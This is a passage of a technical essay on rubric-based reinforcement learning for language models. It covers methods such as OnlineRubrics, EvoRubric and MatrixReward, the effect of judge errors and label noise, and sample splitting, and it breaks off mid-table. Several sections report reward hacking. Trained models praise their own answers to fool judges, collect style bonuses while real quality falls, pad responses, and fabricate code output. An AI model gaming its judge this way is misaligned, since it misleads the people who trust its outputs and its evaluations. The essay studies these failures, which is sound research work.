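Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a fixed rubric can't anticipate everything a model will do during training. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses both earn the points, though one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Models trained on rubrics have also learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice that follows is the most relevant, and this often fools the judge.

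Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. A language model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
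4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.
5. The training program calculates the advantages and updates the policy. The next time the prompt comes up, the process starts again from the human-written criteria.

The instructions to o3-mini state that "any rubric that you introduce should be based on one of the responses". The policy's responses therefore supply the criteria and are also scored against them. The responses used for these two purposes may not overlap completely, because the training settings list 16 rollouts per prompt but only eight comparisons.

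The new criteria can add many points to a rubric. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human-written rubric was worth up to 51 points, and OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43. Some covered steps that the human experts had left out, such as purifying the product. Another required the response not to switch languages midway, which few experts would think to include before seeing it happen. One only repeated the requirement to start from glyoxal.

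The control can be the original model or the policy from one update earlier. A single update changes a model very little, so in the second case o3-mini compares two nearly identical models, and most of the differences it finds come from random sampling.

An evaluator who treated those differences as a finding about the two models would repeat the chatbot team's mistake. In training, however, GRPO compares responses from a single model and makes the higher-scoring ones more common, so nobody is claiming that one model is better than another. If one response includes an important safety warning and another doesn't, a criterion that rewards the warning is useful, even though the difference arose by chance.

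o3-mini may mistake a chance difference between responses for a difference in quality. Suppose the more accurate of two responses also happens to have headings, and o3-mini writes "uses headings" as a criterion. On another prompt, the better response may have none. Such mistakes will roughly cancel over thousands of prompts unless o3-mini has a general bias toward headings, in which case they will keep pushing the model toward using them.

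Using the previous policy worked about as well as using the original model. On held-out prompts with human-written criteria, the two versions scored 63.2 and 62.7 percent on general questions and 41.5 and 41.4 percent on expert ones. OnlineRubrics can apparently produce useful criteria without real differences between the two models.

### EvoRubric

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a single model both to answer prompts and to write criteria. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, then reads them alongside a fixed rubric and writes four sets of new criteria. In one example, about storing insulin, the fixed rubric covers general rules, such as keeping opened insulin for up to 28 days, but some responses give longer times for certain types. The model turns this into a criterion for giving storage times for each type.

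GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model that doesn't change during training, grades all eight responses on the new criteria. Each set of criteria then earns a reward with three main parts:

- **Validity.** A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that it considers wrong, redundant or impossible to check. The reward rises with the share that pass.
- **Discrimination.** The reward also rises with the share of valid criteria on which the eight responses received different verdicts.
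- **Agreement.** The program scores the eight responses with each set and calculates the correlation between one set's scores and the average scores from the others.

The responses' own rewards come from the fixed rubric, criteria saved from earlier visits to the prompt, and the current sets of criteria. The current sets can account for up to a quarter of the rubric reward's range, and they score the same eight responses that the model read when it wrote those sets.

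The agreement check can remove isolated grading errors, but not errors that the sets share. If GPT-OSS-120B misreads one response on one criterion, the other three sets are unlikely to show the same pattern. But if a confident tone misleads it, the response may score higher on many criteria at once, and the sets will agree because they share the error. Guan and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't establish correctness. Their threshold is also low, since a set needs a correlation of only 0.2 for its criteria to count. With eight responses, unrelated scores would exceed 0.2 about 32 percent of the time.

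The validity filter can't catch grading errors either, because it checks the criterion and not the grader's verdicts. "Explains how to store insulin pens" is a valid criterion even if the grader often applies it wrongly.

EvoRubric's memory reduces the overlap. It stores up to ten criteria per prompt, taken from the set with the highest agreement, and applies them to new responses when the prompt comes up again. Training goes through the prompts four times, so a criterion from the first pass can help score three later groups. Chance features of the original eight responses give those later groups no advantage. However, a remembered criterion counts only if it separates the current responses, so those responses still affect which criteria are used to score them.

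### MatrixReward

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, fix the criteria before training but let the rollouts help set their weights. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues pointed out, weighting is a continuous form of selection. For each criterion, a judge compares all 28 pairs among eight rollouts, which gives every rollout a win rate. The program stretches the win rates so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then calculates

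*d*<sub>k</sub> = *σ*<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>l≠k</sub> (1 − *ρ*<sub>kl</sub>)

Here *σ*<sub>k</sub> is the standard deviation of the stretched win rates on criterion *k*, and *ρ*<sub>kl</sub> is their correlation with those on criterion *l*. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the rollouts and doesn't duplicate the others. The program divides each *d*<sub>k</sub> by the sum of all the *d*<sub>k</sub> and blends the result with importance weights set before training.

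Stretching can make a judge's error look like strong discrimination. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good on a criterion, and the judge correctly declares 27 ties but wrongly names a winner in the remaining pair. The winner's win rate is 4/7, the loser's is 3/7, and the other six have 1/2. Stretching turns these into 1, 0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A criterion that ranked all eight rollouts from best to worst would have a standard deviation of 0.33, only a third higher.

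The program calculates rewards from the unstretched win rates, so the false difference normally stays small. But it also treats the best and worst results in the group as the best and worst possible. If the rollouts tie on every other criterion, the wrongly chosen winner gets a quality reward of 1 and the loser gets 0.

Models trained with these weights averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 when Shen and colleagues used only the importance weights. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged both the training rollouts and the benchmarks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning what that judge scores highly.

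### A judge that wrongly fails one answer in twenty

Suppose all eight rollouts meet a criterion, but the judge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing each one, independently of the others. The chance that all eight pass is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66 percent. In the other 34 percent of groups, the judge scores the rollouts differently even though they all meet the criterion. In most of these groups, 28 percent of the total, the judge wrongly fails exactly one rollout.

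A filter that keeps only criteria whose scores vary would drop this criterion from the 66 percent of groups where the judge was right every time and keep it in the 34 percent where the judge made a mistake.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when the rollouts tie on everything else, each passing rollout has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. With seven passes and one failure, that is √(1/7), or +0.38. The failed rollout gets −√7, or −2.65. Training therefore pushes a perfectly good response down seven times as hard as it pushes each of the others up. The criterion's weight makes no difference, because the advantage formula removes the scale.

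Even if the rollouts differ in other ways, one wrong verdict can change a good rollout's advantage from positive to negative. Suppose the rubric has a second criterion with the same weight, which four of the eight rollouts meet. With correct grading, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If the judge wrongly fails one of the four on the first criterion, that rollout's advantage becomes −0.77, the same as for the rollouts that don't meet the second criterion.

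These false advantages arise even without a spread filter, since a criterion that every response passes has no effect anyway. The filter does more harm when a method also rewards a model for writing criteria that survive it, as EvoRubric does. When every response in a group meets a criterion, a judge that wrongly fails 5 percent of responses will split 34 percent of groups, and a vaguer criterion with a 20 percent error rate will split 83 percent. The method therefore encourages the model to write criteria that are hard to judge. It more strongly encourages criteria that capture real differences, because a criterion that each response has an even chance of meeting will split more than 99 percent of groups.

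Vague criteria would also stay longer in EvoRubric's memory, which drops a criterion once every response passes. If all later responses actually met both criteria, the one with the 5 percent error rate would have a 4 percent chance of remaining in memory after three more visits, compared with 58 percent for the one with the 20 percent error rate.

A 5 percent error rate is realistic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, the grader in EvoRubric, wrongly failed a criterion in 3.2 percent of its medical verdicts and 2.4 percent of its science verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 6.8 and 4.4 percent. These are shares of all verdicts, so the error rate among responses that met the criterion must be higher.

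The assumption that errors are independent is less secure. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, graded by fixed rules. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, partly because the answers had similar formats and perhaps because some problems were harder to grade. If a rubric judge's errors were equally correlated and still averaged 5 percent, a common statistical model gives a false difference in about 11 percent of groups, compared with 34 percent if errors were independent. Fewer groups would be affected, but a larger share of those would have several answers wrongly marked as failures.

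### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Judge errors that are unrelated to a response's content don't favour any kind of response in the long run. If one rollout in a group of eight is wrongly failed, each rollout has a one-in-eight chance of getting −2.65 and a seven-in-eight chance of getting +0.38, which averages to zero. The errors make individual updates less accurate but don't push the model in a consistent direction.

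*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with checkable answers. As long as a checker passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones, random errors mainly slow learning and don't change its eventual outcome. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found the same general pattern. They add that random errors can lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed, as it usually is in practice.

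False differences within a group seem to be especially harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and deliberately corrupted 10 percent of the test results. When they reversed the results for whole groups, Qwen3 8B's best score fell only from 90.0 to 89.1 percent. When they reversed the results for individual responses instead, which can create a difference between equally good responses in the same group, it fell to 86.4 percent. The 86.4 percent figure comes from only two training runs, though another model showed a similar drop.

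Errors tied to style don't cancel out. Suppose all eight rollouts meet a criterion, but four sound confident and four sound hesitant. The judge wrongly fails 2 percent of the confident ones and 8 percent of the hesitant ones, so its overall error rate is still 5 percent. In groups with one wrong failure, the confident rollouts have an average advantage of +0.23 and the hesitant ones −0.23. The push is small but in the same direction each time, so the model will gradually learn to sound confident.

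That push ends once every rollout sounds confident, and the model can then keep learning. Wrongly passing bad responses is more dangerous, because the model can earn the reward without doing the task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", they stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python" instead, one model began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

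The same thing can happen with rubrics. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a bonus whenever its response had a certain stylistic feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score on the medical benchmark HealthBench from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

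Judges also have such weaknesses without anyone adding them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and looked at the medical criteria that the model newly passed. All three stronger models rejected 39 percent of these passes early in training and 65 percent by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Constantly changing the criteria might make such weaknesses harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training that ignores a random part of the rubric at each step, and reports that leaving out 30 to 50 percent works best. OnlineRubrics replaces its new criteria at every step, which may offer some of the same protection. Changing the criteria wouldn't help if the judge had a weakness that affected most of them, such as trusting a confident tone.

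Fixed rubrics can miss flaws in the responses, even with a good judge. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 percent. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so there was little reward for leaving anything out. Someone who had read the rollouts might have noticed the padding and added a criterion against it.

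### How well the trained models did

Rezaei and colleagues compared OnlineRubrics with training on human-written criteria alone. They also tried a simpler method in which o3-mini wrote extra criteria after reading one response from the original model. The table gives results in percent, with both versions of OnlineRubrics in the last column.

| Test | Human criteria only | Extra criteria from one response | OnlineRubrics |
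|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubrics, general questions | 61.0 | 62.9 | 62.7 and 63.2 |
| Human-written rubrics, expert questions | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 and 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 46.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 and 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.5 and 30.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 36.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 and 38.1 |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 and 80.5 |

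The tests with human-written rubrics used new prompts and none of the criteria that OnlineRubrics had generated, so the gain of about two points can't come from chance features of the training rollouts. It shows that the extra criteria taught the model something that people had independently asked for. But GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training rollouts and these tests, so a style that it wrongly scored highly in training would raise the test scores too.

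The other tests don't depend on GPT-4.1-mini. On AlpacaEval, where a judge picks the better of two responses, OnlineRubrics gained 8 to 9 points over human criteria alone, but only 2 to 4 after an adjustment for length, so longer responses seem to explain much of the advantage. GPQA Diamond and GSM8K have answer keys, so style can't affect the verdict. The larger gain on GPQA Diamond was 1.9 points, or about four of its 198 questions, and the gains on GSM8K were under one point.

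The simpler method drew its extra criteria from the original model's responses, not from the rollouts being scored. It did nearly as well as OnlineRubrics on the human-written rubrics and worse on the other tests. This doesn't show that drawing criteria from the scored rollouts helps, because OnlineRubrics also compares two responses, while the simpler method reads only one. Comparing pairs of responses from the original model would have separated the two explanations.

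Guan and colleagues tested EvoRubric on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, with three training runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude played no part in training, so this is a better check on the judge's influence. The smaller of their two models averaged 56.3 with EvoRubric, 52.9 with a fixed rubric, and 53.2 when an untrained model of the same size wrote new criteria during training. The larger model averaged 61.1 with EvoRubric and 59.1 with each of the alternatives. Adding new criteria during training made almost no difference by itself, and the gain appeared only when the model also learned to write better ones.

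They then removed one part of EvoRubric at a time and tested the smaller model on two medical benchmarks.

| Training method | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Fixed rubric | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without the reward for discrimination | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Without the agreement check | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Without memory | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Without the validity filter | 43.1 | 47.8 |

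Without the reward for discrimination, EvoRubric did no better on HealthBench than a fixed rubric. That reward should not have helped this much if most of the score differences between responses had been random grading errors. The result doesn't rule out grading errors tied to style, because a style that misleads GPT-OSS-120B might mislead Claude too.

The results on LLMEval-Med are less encouraging. The full method beat the fixed rubric by less than a point, and every version with a part removed did worse than the fixed rubric. Without the validity filter, the model did worse after training than before.

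Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics examined the criteria in memory for 20 prompts. At the end of training, they judged 8 of 157 criteria invalid, compared with 75 of 192 when EvoRubric ran without its filter. Most of the invalid criteria from the unfiltered run contradicted medical facts, duplicated other criteria or required an irrelevant style or length. Even with the filter, the invalid share rose from 1 percent after the first pass through the prompts to 5 percent after the fourth.

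The annotators also compared final responses to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred EvoRubric's response on 21 prompts and that of the model trained with an untrained criteria writer on 14, and called 15 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 31 percent of the time. EvoRubric's advantage was much clearer for conciseness (27 to 5) and relevance (29 to 6), two of the qualities that declined under the fixed rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It was about even on factual accuracy (20 to 19) and behind on completeness. The annotators didn't compare it with the model trained on a fixed rubric, so there is no human evidence on whether adding new criteria is better than keeping the rubric fixed.

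None of these tests measured how often the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, misgraded the training rollouts on the new criteria. The annotators checked whether the criteria made sense and whether the final responses were good. Guan and colleagues could have asked people to regrade a sample of the rollouts and counted how many of the differences were real. Comparing the error rates for confident and hesitant responses, or for long and short ones, would then show whether the errors were likely to cancel out or accumulate.

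The effect of the overlap itself is also unknown. A team could measure it by training two models the same way, except that one gets its criteria from the rollouts being scored and the other from a separate batch sampled from the same policy for the same prompt.

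## Do criteria fitted to human labels capture quality or noise?

Developers can learn criteria from preference pairs instead of from the rollouts they are about to reward. Each pair has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response someone preferred. A language model reads the pair and proposes criteria that might explain the label. A judge then uses those criteria to compare the two responses, and the developer keeps the criteria if the judge picks the preferred response. The developer uses the kept criteria to train a model that writes rubrics for new prompts.

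The human label adds information that the responses alone don't contain. But it records only which response won, and an accidental feature such as headings can explain the win just as well as a real difference in quality can.

### CDRRM and OpenRubrics

In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a large language model first assesses each of two responses on points such as logic and safety, quoting passages as evidence. The model is then given the label showing which response won, compares the two assessments, and writes a short rubric to explain the result. A judge compares the responses using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the label. They used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write rubrics.

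The smaller model reads both responses in a new pair before it writes its rubric. In one example, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The worse response is long, has headings and bullet points, and breaks off mid-sentence. The model's rubric requires an answer that is not cut off mid-sentence and has no unrequested headings or bullet points. Being cut off is a real fault, but the rule against headings and bullet points may be either a real requirement or just another difference between these two responses.

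*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) filters rubrics in the same way. The model that wrote a rubric uses it to judge the pair of responses again, and the rubric is kept only if the verdict matches the label. For longer ranked lists of responses, a rubric needs to get only half of the pairs right, and the researchers drop the pairs it gets wrong. With six pairs, coin tosses would reach that threshold 66 percent of the time, and every remaining pair would seem to support the rubric.

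The main difference is that the trained OpenRubrics model sees only the prompt, so it can't tailor a criterion to the responses it will help grade. It can still learn flawed criteria from the labels. For science and medical prompts, two reward models (models trained to predict preferences), rather than people, picked the best and worst responses. A rubric that explains such a label may describe the reward models' biases. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can leave biases from models and datasets. CDRRM has the same problem because it takes its pairs from the OpenRubrics collection.

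### A reason for almost every error

Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button and labels the worse response as better. A model proposes ten rubrics for the pair, each with an independent 30 percent chance of agreeing with the wrong label. The chance that none agrees is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent. A filter that keeps only the rubrics that agree with the label would therefore keep at least one that supports the error in about 97 percent of such pairs.

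The filter removes more labelling errors when each pair gets fewer attempts. Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong and each rubric favours the better response 70 percent of the time. With one rubric per pair, 63 percent of all pairs pass with a correct label and 3 percent pass with a wrong one, so errors fall from 10 percent of the data to 4.5 percent of the pairs that pass. With ten attempts per pair and one surviving rubric kept for each, nearly every pair passes, and 9.7 percent of those that pass are still mislabelled.

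CDRRM and OpenRubrics describe one rubric per pair, which is the better case, but their models are given the label before writing the rubric. A model asked to explain a wrong label will probably succeed more than 30 percent of the time. If it explained 80 percent of wrong labels and 95 percent of correct ones, errors would still make up 8.6 percent of the filtered data.

Ten rubrics for the same pair also won't be independent. For example, a rubric might have a 55 percent chance of matching the wrong label in half of the mislabelled pairs, where the responses are close, and a 5 percent chance in the other half, where one response is obviously worse. The average is still 30 percent, but at least one of the ten rubrics would survive in only 70 percent of these pairs.

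In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small language models write 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs of responses, then checked how each rubric changed the same model's verdict. In 4,648 pairs (93 percent) for Qwen3 and 4,903 (98 percent) for Tulu 3, at least one rubric pushed the model towards the labelled response and another pushed it towards the other response. So in most pairs, these models could produce a reason for either label. A stronger judge might be harder to mislead.

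Kawabata and Sugawara used the misleading rubrics to teach a judge which rubrics to ignore. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3 judge averaged 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for a judge trained on the same labels without rubrics. But the labels also determined which rubrics counted as misleading, so a wrong label would have taught the judge to distrust a good rubric.

### What limits the damage

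Random labelling errors, like random judge errors, partly cancel when a model learns from thousands of pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that corrupting 25 percent of labels at random lowered reward models' accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. In *PaTaRM* (2025), flipping 10 to 20 percent of labels even raised the method's peak score, although a training run's peak score is partly luck. Both results are indirect evidence, since neither paper measured how many false explanations a filter lets through.

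Developers can also require a criterion to match the human labels on many pairs. A criterion unrelated to the labels will match any one of them half the time, but it will match at least 15 out of 20 only 2 percent of the time. A developer who tried 1,000 such criteria would still keep about 20, so those 20 need to be tested again on new pairs.

Liu, Yan and colleagues tested their rubrics on three benchmarks of new response pairs. A Qwen3-8B judge picked the preferred response 76.4 percent of the time without a rubric and 85.8 percent with CDRRM's rubrics. The judge scored 79.0 percent with rubrics from a model trained on simpler rubrics, which were written without separate assessments of each response. Rubrics that captured only quirks of the training pairs couldn't have produced these gains. Training on 12,000 pairs instead of 1,000 raised accuracy only from 85.6 to 86.0 percent, which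 suggests that the model mostly learned general ways of comparing responses. The comparison doesn't show how much the label filter contributed.

Testing on unseen pairs can't reveal an error that the training and test labels share, such as a preference for long answers. Pairs in which style and quality conflict are a better test. The hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, pairs a good response with a more polished but worse one. CDRRM scored 81.1 percent on these pairs, compared with 76.1 percent for the best of the other models compared, so its rubrics capture more than a preference for polish.

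### Tuning the judge's prompt

A developer can also keep the rubric and tune the judge's instructions, choosing whichever wording agrees best with human grades. This creates the same winner's curse. If the judge would agree with people on 70 percent of answers in the long run under each of 20 wordings, and the errors are independent across wordings, the best wording will agree on about 82 percent of a sample of 50 graded answers. The gap would be smaller if the wordings tended to produce errors on the same answers.

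*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five methods of automated grading on four tests with expert grades: school essays, responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers about biology, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric in one prompt. In metaprompting, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. A third method split the rubric into items that the judge graded one at a time, and a fourth split it into weighted sub-criteria. In the fifth, a program called DSPy searched for the wording that gave the smallest grading error.

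Dev and colleagues had few expert grades, so they tuned the DSPy prompts on synthetic answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to earn a particular score, and they kept the answer only if a second model gave it that score. An expert then looked for grading mistakes. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error on the real tests, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

| Test | Whole rubric in one prompt | Metaprompting | Rubric split up | DSPy |
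|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Across five judge models and four tests, DSPy did worse than the simplest method in 19 of 20 comparisons. Dev and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the synthetic answers. The sub-criteria weights, also tuned on synthetic answers, may have overfitted too.

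Overfitting is plausible, but so are other explanations. Metaprompting did badly on HarmBench without any tuning to grades, so a complicated prompt can fail for other reasons. On the DNA logs, four of the five judge models had the same error with DSPy and identical results in the significance tests. They probably gave the logs the same grades as each other, which looks more like a broken prompt than a subtle misfit. The synthetic answers may also have been unlike the real ones. Testing the tuned prompts on new synthetic answers would help, because good results there would mean the main problem was unrealistic answers, not overfitting to chance features of the tuning set.

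### What rubrics miss when nobody has read the responses

Writing criteria from the prompt alone avoids fitting them to the responses, but Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that judges are often less accurate with such criteria than without a rubric. The table shows how often judges picked the right response without a rubric (before the arrow) and with one (after it). Rubric-ARM is a pair of models, a rubric writer and a judge, trained on preference pairs.

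| Judge | Rubric writer | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 50.6% | 82.4% → 78.0% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 62.0% → 60.8% | 85.5% → 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% → 68.7% | 89.7% → 88.0% |

Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's mistakes. It attributed 34 percent to missing criteria and 24 percent to criteria that were rigid or didn't fit the task. The researchers think these failures come mainly from writing rubrics without seeing the responses.

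Their own results suggest that the skill of the rubric writer also matters. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, still without seeing the responses, overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 57.0 percent, the same as with no rubric. Accuracy on precise instructions rose from 30 to 41 percent, but accuracy on safety fell from 70 to 53 percent. Testing the same writer with and without access to the responses would show how much of the problem comes from not having read them.

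Yue and colleagues got better results from guidance that a judge reuses for a whole domain, such as mathematics or safety. A model wrote this guidance after reading 100 labelled cases, and the researchers chose the version that scored best on those cases. On other cases from RewardBench 2, the guidance raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.0 to 70.5 percent. Fitting to labels can therefore help when the same guidance has to work for many prompts. But the test cases came from the same benchmark as the 100 labelled ones, so part of the gain may come from learning how RewardBench 2's builders label responses.

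A rubric writer can also learn from responses that nobody plans to grade. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from prompts, then revise them after comparing responses from other models. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied set of responses came from several strong models. The researchers then used each set of rubrics to train a Qwen model.

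The table shows how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B on medical questions and the trained model's score on HealthBench. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two strong or two weak responses. Ties count as errors, so agreement below 50 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

| Responses used to revise the rubrics | Medical questions won | HealthBench | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses |
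|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Great responses helped more than good ones, especially in telling strong responses apart. In one case, two great responses to a question about a patient with serious symptoms had tied, and GPT-4.1 added a criterion for recommending an urgent scan, which only one of them did. Good responses more often led to basic corrections, such as a penalty for an obvious mistake.

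GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the contests between models, so shared preferences could explain some of the improvement. The HealthBench scores are a better check because the criteria came from physicians. Using four pairs also meant more rounds of revision, which may explain part of the gain over one pair. Still, the rubrics improved without GPT-4.1 having read the responses they were used to grade, so evaluators can get much of the benefit of reading outputs without making the evaluation circular.

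### Testing criteria on synthetic pairs

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion on responses that a model writes for that purpose. In the first test, the model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer meets it. Another call to a language model compares the two versions without a human label.

This test can make a useless criterion look good. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two steps. Removing both steps leaves the answer with no explanation, so the original wins, even though one sentence saying that only 29 isn't divisible by 3 would have been enough.

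The second test therefore starts with the best response the model can write without meeting the criterion, then edits that response to meet it. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if the version that meets it wins in both tests. A criterion that made no difference would pass both tests a quarter of the time if the comparisons were coin tosses.

On nine sets of preference pairs, the resulting rubrics picked the preferred response 79.2 percent of the time on average. Three models trained to write rubrics from labelled pairs, including the one from OpenRubrics, scored between 65.1 and 67.7 percent. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the rubrics for the new method. Prompting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write a rubric directly gave 71.1 percent, so the synthetic tests and repeated revision added about 8 points.

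The biggest gain was on reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 62.1 to 89.6 percent. A model that writes and compares several solutions has more chances to find the right answer and include it in the rubric. On chat questions, which have no single right answer, the new method had little or no advantage over Rubric-ARM, which learns rubrics from labels. It scored 68.0 percent to Rubric-ARM's 66.3 on RM-Bench's chat questions, and 77.0 percent to Rubric-ARM's 78.0 on RewardBench's hard ones.

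Synthetic pairs remove labelling errors, but the only judgement of quality then comes from the model that compares responses. If that model is biased towards longer answers, the criterion "gives more detail" could pass both tests every time.

### Criteria from the task

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, derive criteria from the prompt alone but use labels to choose their training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes one rubric without seeing the responses or the label, then grades each response separately. A pair goes into the training data if the preferred response scores higher, which happened for 73 percent of 41,388 pairs. In about 20 percent, the rejected response scored higher, and either the rubric or the label could have been wrong.

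This filter can still keep a wrong label by luck, but the model can't invent a criterion to explain it. The trained system, ReVeR, picked the preferred response 68.1 percent of the time across 11 test sets. Two larger systems that learned rubrics from labelled pairs, OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, scored 63.9 and 66.3 percent. ReVeR's judge can also run short programs, for example to count words, which probably explains part of its lead on tests of instruction following. Both older systems did better on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, scoring 88.2 and 89.4 percent to ReVeR's 81.0.

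Liu and Wang also compared the rubrics themselves with expert-written ones, using F1, which penalises both missing and extra criteria. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on prompts with detailed instructions, while Rubric-ARM scored 23.6 and 34.9. The experts had also worked from the prompt alone, which may favour ReVeR.

The researchers then trained ReVeR's rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric reproduced a label. Average accuracy rose by one point, to 69.1 percent, but the match with the experts' rubrics fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on detailed instructions. A rubric earned no reward if the two responses tied, so including a requirement that both met or both failed didn't help. Explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish became less common, and general qualities such as accuracy took their place.

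On the prompts with expert rubrics, label agreement barely changed, from 52.7 to 52.3 percent on chat and from 61.0 to 62.1 percent on detailed instructions. A developer who checked only label agreement wouldn't have noticed that the rubrics were leaving out more of what the user had asked for.

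## What does splitting the sample fix, and what does it cost?

The chatbot team could have avoided its mistake by setting aside half of the answers before anyone read them, writing criteria from the other half, and scoring only the half it had set aside. Statisticians call this sample splitting.

If two chatbots are identical and a team picks the best of 20 candidate criteria after reading half the sample, 25 answers from each, the chosen criterion would favour chatbot A by about 26 points on average in that half. In the other half, the expected gap is zero, and an ordinary significance test would report a false winner only about 5 percent of the time.

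### Codebooks and rubrics

Social scientists have the same problem when they run experiments whose results are texts. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) describe it in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* using a "codebook function", *g*. This is any rule that turns a text into something researchers can count, such as whether a politician's biography mentions a legal career. A rubric does the same for a chatbot's answer, reducing several hundred words to a few verdicts.

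Researchers rarely get *g* from theory alone. They usually read some of the texts first, and using those same texts to estimate an effect creates two problems.

One problem is that the categories depend on who happened to receive the treatment. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on four people. The table shows what each person would write about with and without the treatment.

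| Person | With the treatment | Without the treatment |
|---|---|---|
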